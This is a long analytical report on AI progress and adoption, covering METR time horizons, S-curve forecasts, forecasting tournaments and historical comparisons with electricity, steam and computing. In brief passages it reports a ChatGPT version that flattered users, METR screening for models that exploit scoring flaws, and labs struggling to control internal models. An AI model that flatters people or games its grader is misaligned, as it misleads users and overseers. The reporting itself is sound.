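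Patel could explain this result by saying that AI still can't do the jobs that come after writing the code, while those who believe in lag could say that firms haven't yet rebuilt those jobs around it. One way to decide would be to watch what happens when a better model comes out. If AI's capability is the limit, output should rise soon afterwards in most firms that use the new model. If firms first need to reorganise, output should rise mainly in those that change how they work, even with an old model. The evidence from 2026 suggests that lag explains much of who uses AI but not why its users gain so little. Patel is therefore right that more users wouldn't be enough, but wrong to treat lag as only an excuse.

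### How use feeds capability

Customers' payments help to buy the computing power that trains models, and better models then attract more customers, a cycle OpenAI calls a flywheel. But customers now pay for only part of that computing power. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, about five years of revenue at its rate then. According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*, Google's parent Alphabet plans to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Google took in $119.8 billion in the second quarter, $94.5 billion of it from the division that includes search and advertising, so an older business pays for much of its AI.

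Adoption still matters because investors look at user growth when they decide how much to lend or invest. But the number of users is a poor guide to revenue. Businesses supply more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and about one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription in March. A few large customers who triple their spending can pay for more computing power than millions of people who use the free version once a week.

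Users also supply data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected requests that customers had typed into earlier models, had contractors write and rank answers, and trained a new model on the results. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The training used tens of thousands of requests, a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT receives in a day.

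More feedback from users doesn't always make a model better. In April 2025 OpenAI began training ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Patel also expects diminishing returns when AI systems learn from their work. He argues that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. He adds that the supposed advantage of having many users has done little to reduce competition between chat companies. As with Waymo's cars, varied experience seems to matter more to developers than reaching a large share of the population.

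### Stronger models that the public cannot use

AI companies always have a model before their customers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, a safety document published with it in March 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates with a weaker model, which its first hundred million users tried. A survey of ChatGPT users that winter would have shown that the chatbot was popular, but not that OpenAI already had a better model.

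Companies can also limit who gets a model. Rijo reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on one index of AI quality in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs the index, said only selected users could try the model at the time.

The gap may now be wider than it was with GPT-4. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Their employees are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Public use of a model kept internal would stay at zero however capable the model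 became.

Companies can benefit from such a model without the public's help, because their own researchers can use it to build the next one. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

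## Language-model capability: forecasts from trends and from S-curves

The number of ChatGPT users doesn't measure how good the model is, so forecasters use tests to track capability. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Some forecasters have extended this measure along an exponential trend, and others have fitted an S-curve to it. Their predictions for 2026 were incompatible, so the year was a fair test of both methods.

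### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Each AI model then tries each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

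Longer tasks are usually harder, and METR fits a logistic function to the results to describe how a model's success falls off. Here the S-curve runs along task length instead of time. The chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on:

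- 80% of 12-minute tasks
- 50% of two-hour tasks
- 40% of four-hour tasks
- 22% of 16-hour tasks

Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. People who quote different horizons for the same model can seem to disagree when they don't.

The name "time horizon" misleads people in other ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on its own, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

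If the horizon of the best models doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found the same long-run doubling time, but a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Another METR update, on 20 November 2026, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), which is a factor of ten a year.

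### The latest values and how far to trust them

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
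| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | measured by May 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | measured by November 2026 | about a working week | measured on new, longer tasks |

The first five rows come from METR's January calculation. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised figure for Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours.

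By 2026 the models could solve nearly every task in the test, leaving few failures from which to estimate their limits, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

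Measured horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 between METR's old task set and its new one, although the model hadn't changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in them as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

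The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for a model. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with relatively little improvement, while the same tenfold growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. If that is right, the growth since early 2025 reflects more improvement than growth by the same multiple did in 2023 and 2024.

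### The S-curve of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a different curve, a logistic function, to METR's data on horizon against release date. They used the 15 models that were the best available when released, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint, or inflection point, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

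The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around 100 minutes on METR's old task set. If that was the midpoint of a logistic curve, the ceiling would be a little over three hours. METR had rejected logistic fits because early data can't determine the ceiling, as with mobile phones.

The result also depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR used its logarithm. If a curve gives 10 minutes for a model that managed one minute, the tenfold error adds 81 to the total. If it gives 160 minutes for a model that managed 173, the error is under 8% but adds 169. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the earlier years of steady exponential growth barely affect it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their curve with METR's on this measure isn't fair.

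Their second model is more interesting because it proposes a cause. It separates the underlying language model from "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through many intermediate steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the γs are constants estimated in the fit. Because the parts multiply, their product can look like one smooth exponential if reasoning takes off just as the base flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a chain of such S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off. In their fit, the base passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

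An earlier version of *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* aimed only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it called continued exponential growth plausible. The version accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same aim but a bolder title.

Later models exceeded the simple curve's ceiling. In December, seven weeks before the preprint came out, METR published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include three hours. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of that interval was above five hours. METR's new task set had raised some estimates, GPT-5's by 55%, but that can't account for a horizon more than three times the ceiling.

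The two-part model held up a little longer because it predicted no slowdown until the middle of the year. In November METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a week. The plain exponential was also too low. Doubling GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173-minute horizon every seven months gives about 6.4 hours by July 2026, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. Ge and colleagues were right that the data couldn't show which curve to use, but their curve would have given a much worse forecast than METR's.

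### Alexander's rule for when a trend will end

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that every exponential must eventually flatten but objected to assuming that it will flatten now. His examples of this mistake included the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters, who predicted every year that solar installation was about to stop accelerating. He put the Pennsylvania curve first on his list.

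The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, which holds that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning goes like this:

- Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, and call the part already gone f, a fraction between 0 and 1.
- If the trend has lasted t years so far, its whole lifetime is t/f.
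- It ends within the next s years only if t/f is less than t + s, so f has to be greater than t/(t + s).
- Every value of f is equally likely, so the probability of this is s/(t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%.

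The rule's weakest assumption is the choice of start date. METR's faster doubling time dates from about 2024. In May 2026 that trend was less than two and a half years old, and under the rule it has about a 45% chance of ending within two more. This is the reference class problem again, because the result depends on which start date is chosen. The rule also assumes that today is an ordinary moment, but people started arguing about this trend because it had become dramatic. "Ending" covers any change of shape, so part of the 22% is the chance that progress speeds up.

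Alexander's examples all show the same kind of error, and examples of the opposite error are just as easy to find. Brooks's iPod trend was five years old in 2007, so the rule would have given it a 50% chance of lasting another five years, but the trend collapsed almost at once. One case can't show that the 50% estimate was wrong, but nobody has yet tested the rule on a large sample of technology trends chosen in advance.

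Still, it's a reasonable default for anyone who can't name a cause that would slow AI down. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, names one. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Companies had been increasing their spending on this method very fast from a small base, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget. The post therefore expected a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures showed no sign of a slowdown, but the forecast still has a year to run.

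### Other forecasts of time horizons

Some forecasters overestimated these horizons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, and that GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours by METR's measure at the time. The first model clearly past eight hours arrived six months later.

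Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026. On 14 January her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 (Cotra 2026). She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 came out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. The published figure in late November was about 40 hours, so her first median was too low and her revised guess looks too high.

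AI 2027 is a scenario in which Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others described month by month how AI might overtake human researchers. It included many numbers, so it can be checked more systematically. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was small compared with the errors of people who had expected much less.

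### The MATH test and the 2022 tournament

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The best model solved about 7% of them. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%. The researchers thought bigger models wouldn't be enough and the field would probably need new algorithms.

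That August Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score as of June in each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% for 2022, 20.7% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025.

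Google had trained Minerva further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers to each problem. None of these was a radically new algorithm, but together they worked far better than the forecasters expected. Speech researchers had made a similar mistake in 2009, two years before neural networks ended the plateau in speech recognition. The forecasters weren't simply pessimists, since in the same contest they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

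The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It was mainly about threats to humanity by 2100 but included short-term questions so that the answers could be checked. In 2025 the institute published the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems had by then achieved.

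| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is the most striking of these. The median expert expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

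Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. Across all the short-term questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters rely on base rates, and in 2022 the base rate for a machine winning a mathematics medal was zero. The four rows in the table are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

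### What a test score doesn't show

By the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the MATH problems, which left little room for improvement, and scores have been nearly flat since. AI kept improving at mathematics during that time and reached Olympiad gold, but the MATH scores could not show it. The time horizon was supposed to avoid this problem, because tasks can always be longer, but METR can only measure up to the longest tasks it has, so it had to build a new set in 2026.

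A gain on a test can also overstate how much models have improved, because test makers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and companies can most easily train models on those same tasks by reinforcement learning. METR's November update included work that a program can't mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that its agents do considerably worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it passes.

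OpenAI's records of its own work show the same gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work at around two hours, compared with a week on METR's tests. Success also varied by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

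In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such records discredit the famous charts. He used an index of many tests to estimate that the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. He adds that the in-house horizon is growing far more slowly than forecast.

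Whether it is growing slowly depends on the success rate. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's two bands in each month, gives roughly these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. These estimates rest on only two bands, and the 80% figures lie well outside them, but they show clearly enough that OpenAI's agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are getting reliable at short ones. Naam is therefore right about the size of the gap, but right about slow growth only for people who need an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

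A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of test results.

### Forecasts that disagree by twenty years

Forecasters now disagree widely about how far these trends will go. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, expects AI researchers to become superhuman, meaning that a company would do better with them alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every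 task before 2028.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead no longer rely mainly on time horizons. In April, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. But the trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what horizon full automation requires. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. By August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed this dependence on the required horizon as a huge weakness, and they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

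Their main evidence in November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several extrapolations. Extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles pointed to late 2027. Their full model, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, gave February 2027 once they had matched it to METR's estimate.

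Much therefore depends on one number. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic required METR to redact much of the supporting evidence. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own a month earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports very different forecasts. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone is no harder than the AI Futures Project's and arguably easier, since AI has to beat very good professionals, not the best. The panel answered before the autumn's models and METR's report on Anthropic, but those are unlikely to explain a twenty-year difference.

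Past errors suggest that the AI Futures Project's dates are too early and the panel's too late. If progress again runs at 65% to 75% of the expected pace, the project's date for an even chance of AI that beats top experts moves from around the start of 2028 to the middle of that year. In 2022, the superforecasters expected Olympiad gold in 13 years and the experts expected it in eight, but it took three. Shrinking the panel's intervals in the same proportions gives about 2031 for the superforecasters and 2035 for the experts, which brings all the forecasts to within about seven years of each other. The panel's correction is crude because it relies on a single contest that was unusually easy to mark, and much of what professionals do is hard to mark.

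## Electricity, steam and computing as a comparison

Even if forecasters agreed on the year when AI will beat top professionals, they would still need to estimate when output, wages and prices would change, because firms would first have to adopt the AI and reorganise around it. Economists who study this delay seldom compare AI with phones. Many compare it with general-purpose technologies, a small group that includes steam power, electricity and computing.

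*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives the usual criteria for a general purpose technology. It has a lot of room to improve, has many uses, goes into many products and processes, and works best in combination with other technologies, including some that nobody has invented yet. That need for other inventions is the main reason to compare AI with electricity, steam and computing rather than with gadgets. A new phone is useful on the day someone buys it, whereas a factory owner who bought an electric motor in 1900 gained little until engineers had worked out new buildings and ways of working. Generative AI is like the phone for someone who asks it for a recipe, but an insurance company that wants it to handle claims is more like the factory owner, because it also needs new ways of working.

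### How factories changed over to electricity

The economic historian Paul David wrote a short paper in 1990, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had not yet made the economy more productive. A dynamo is an electric generator, and David thought its history had followed the same course. The main dates are these:

- Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, and his first central power station opened in New York in 1882.
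- Factories began using electric motors in about 1884, going by Devine (1983).
- Around 1900, electricity lit 3% of American homes and supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work. Steam still supplied about 80%.
- Electricity's share of factory power was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

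Productivity in American manufacturing hardly grew until the end of this period. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

The reason is how steam factories worked. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the shafts, belts and building, and saved only on power. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs, halving the power bill cut total costs by 1.5%.

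Many factories then moved to "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories no longer needed such strong walls and could occupy a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

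Unit drive was most profitable in a new building, and owners had little reason to tear down a steam factory that still worked. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills found that unit drive cost 10% to 27% more to install than group drive, not counting savings on the building. American firms switched in the 1920s, when they were building many new plants and could buy cheap power from regional utilities.

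Electricity and rising wages both contributed to the surge. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labor market reinforced each other. Britain's experience supports this view, because its factories had about as much electric power as America's by the end of the 1930s, yet their productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

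Countries that started later also electrified faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by 1930 Japan's factories were more electrified than America's, using foreign technology. Late adopters could copy a finished factory design and skip the experiments.

### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer, partly because the early engines were poor. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, begins with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines and burned so much fuel that it made sense mainly where coal was almost free. Someone who saw it could have predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engineers first had to make engines efficient, then able to turn a wheel smoothly, then light enough to move.

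The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that, before 1830, steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. He put the peak contribution at about 0.4 points a year, between 1850 and 1870, about eighty years after James Watt's first commercial engines.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 but by 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

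Economists offered three explanations: the statistics missed much of the improvement, people had oversold computers, or the gains would come late, as they had with electricity. David found some truth in all three. But he calculated that the shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained only about 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. He had argued since 1989 that the gains would come late, and he expected them once firms had changed their methods, skills and organisation.

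Growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% a year over the next nine years. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed roughly two-thirds of the early acceleration to computers. Growth then fell back to about its earlier rate, so the surge from computers was shorter than David's comparison suggested.

| | First demonstration | Useful performance | On general sale | Use by 10% | Use by half | Productivity surge |
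|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (share of British industrial power) | 1712 | 1712, for pumping mines | 1710s | between 1760 and 1800 | soon after 1830 | after 1830 |
| Electric motor (share of US factory power) | 1830s | about 1884 | 1880s | soon after 1900 | about 1919 | 1919 to 1929 |
| Computer (share of US workers using one) | 1940s | 1940s, for calculation | 1951 | before 1984 | about 1997 | 1995 to 2004 |

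In each case, productivity rose at about the time use reached half. Three cases can't establish a rule. The measures also differ, because the computer row counts people who used a computer at all, while the other two show how much of the work the technology did.

### Adoption lags in many countries

Electricity, steam and computing are three cases chosen by historians. They provide an analogy, but a reference class needs more cases. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, collected data on 15 technologies in 166 countries since 1820. They define the adoption lag as the time between when a technology is invented and when a country adopts it. Records of first use are often missing, so they infer the adoption date from the shape of the usage curve. After allowing for income, growth in use slows fastest soon after a technology arrives, so a country whose growth is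 slowing fast probably adopted it recently.

For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn count from an American steamboat patent of 1788. They estimate adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Their method failed to give a plausible and precise date for about a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. Across the rest, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010.

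*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Invention year used | Average lag, Comin and Hobijn | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
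| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | not included | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that it shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers. The decline can't stay linear. If it continued at that rate from the internet's eight-year lag, the lag would fall below zero for anything invented after about 2002. Fink and colleagues instead use a decline of about 1.1% per year of invention, which halves the lag roughly every 60 years. Their equation gives a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022.

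Their separate equation for inventions since 1990 gives about a year and a half, but it is based on three generations of mobile network, and the data include everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. Solar power and electric cars took roughly three times as long as the general trend implies, mostly because they were expensive for decades. The start dates are also debatable. The electric car's start date comes from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were buying electric cars around 1900.

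Getting AI into a country is hardly an obstacle, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. How much they use it matters more. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies don't follow logistic curves when diffusion is measured by the amount of use as well as the number of users. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries were closing the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

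### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so calling AI "normal" is a strong claim about its importance. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They separate four stages. In slides with the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan gives examples: a language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and adaptation comes when people change how they work and live. Each stage has its own speed limit:

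- Turning a method into a product takes experience of the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Companies also hold much of their knowledge in people's heads, where no model can read it.
- Early adopters have to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published later.
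- Adaptation requires firms, professions and governments to change their rules, and this is where electrification took longest.

The limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

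This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they were puzzled when readers became more sympathetic to their view after GPT-5 disappointed people. Evidence about how much people use AI could refute their prediction, but METR's time horizons can't, because they measure capabilities.

So far that evidence is mixed. They cited an estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. By spring 2026 the figure was 6.3%, much higher but still low. They also argued that ChatGPT's rapid early growth proved little, because its user count had risen only from 100 million to 200 million a year later. It has since reached 1.2 billion a week, so the slowdown they pointed to didn't last.

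### What the critics say

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts much of the economics and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it must be like past technologies. Her objection is sound, because we would expect almost any technology to have gradual effects early on, including one that later proves unlike the others.

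Other critics argue that AI differs from the electric motor because a capable AI might do much of its own installation. It might read a firm's old software, write the code to connect to it, and draft new procedures, whereas a motor couldn't redesign a factory. Patel's argument that AIs should be easier to take on than new employees relies on the same idea. People still do much of this work, and OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Better engineering also can't remove every obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not modernising is enormous.

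AI also needs less new equipment, at least for office work. Steam-powered factories lasted for decades, and owners waited for them to wear out before switching to electricity, whereas most offices already have the computers that a chatbot needs. This is probably the critics' strongest point, though it applies much less to physical work, because robots are new equipment.

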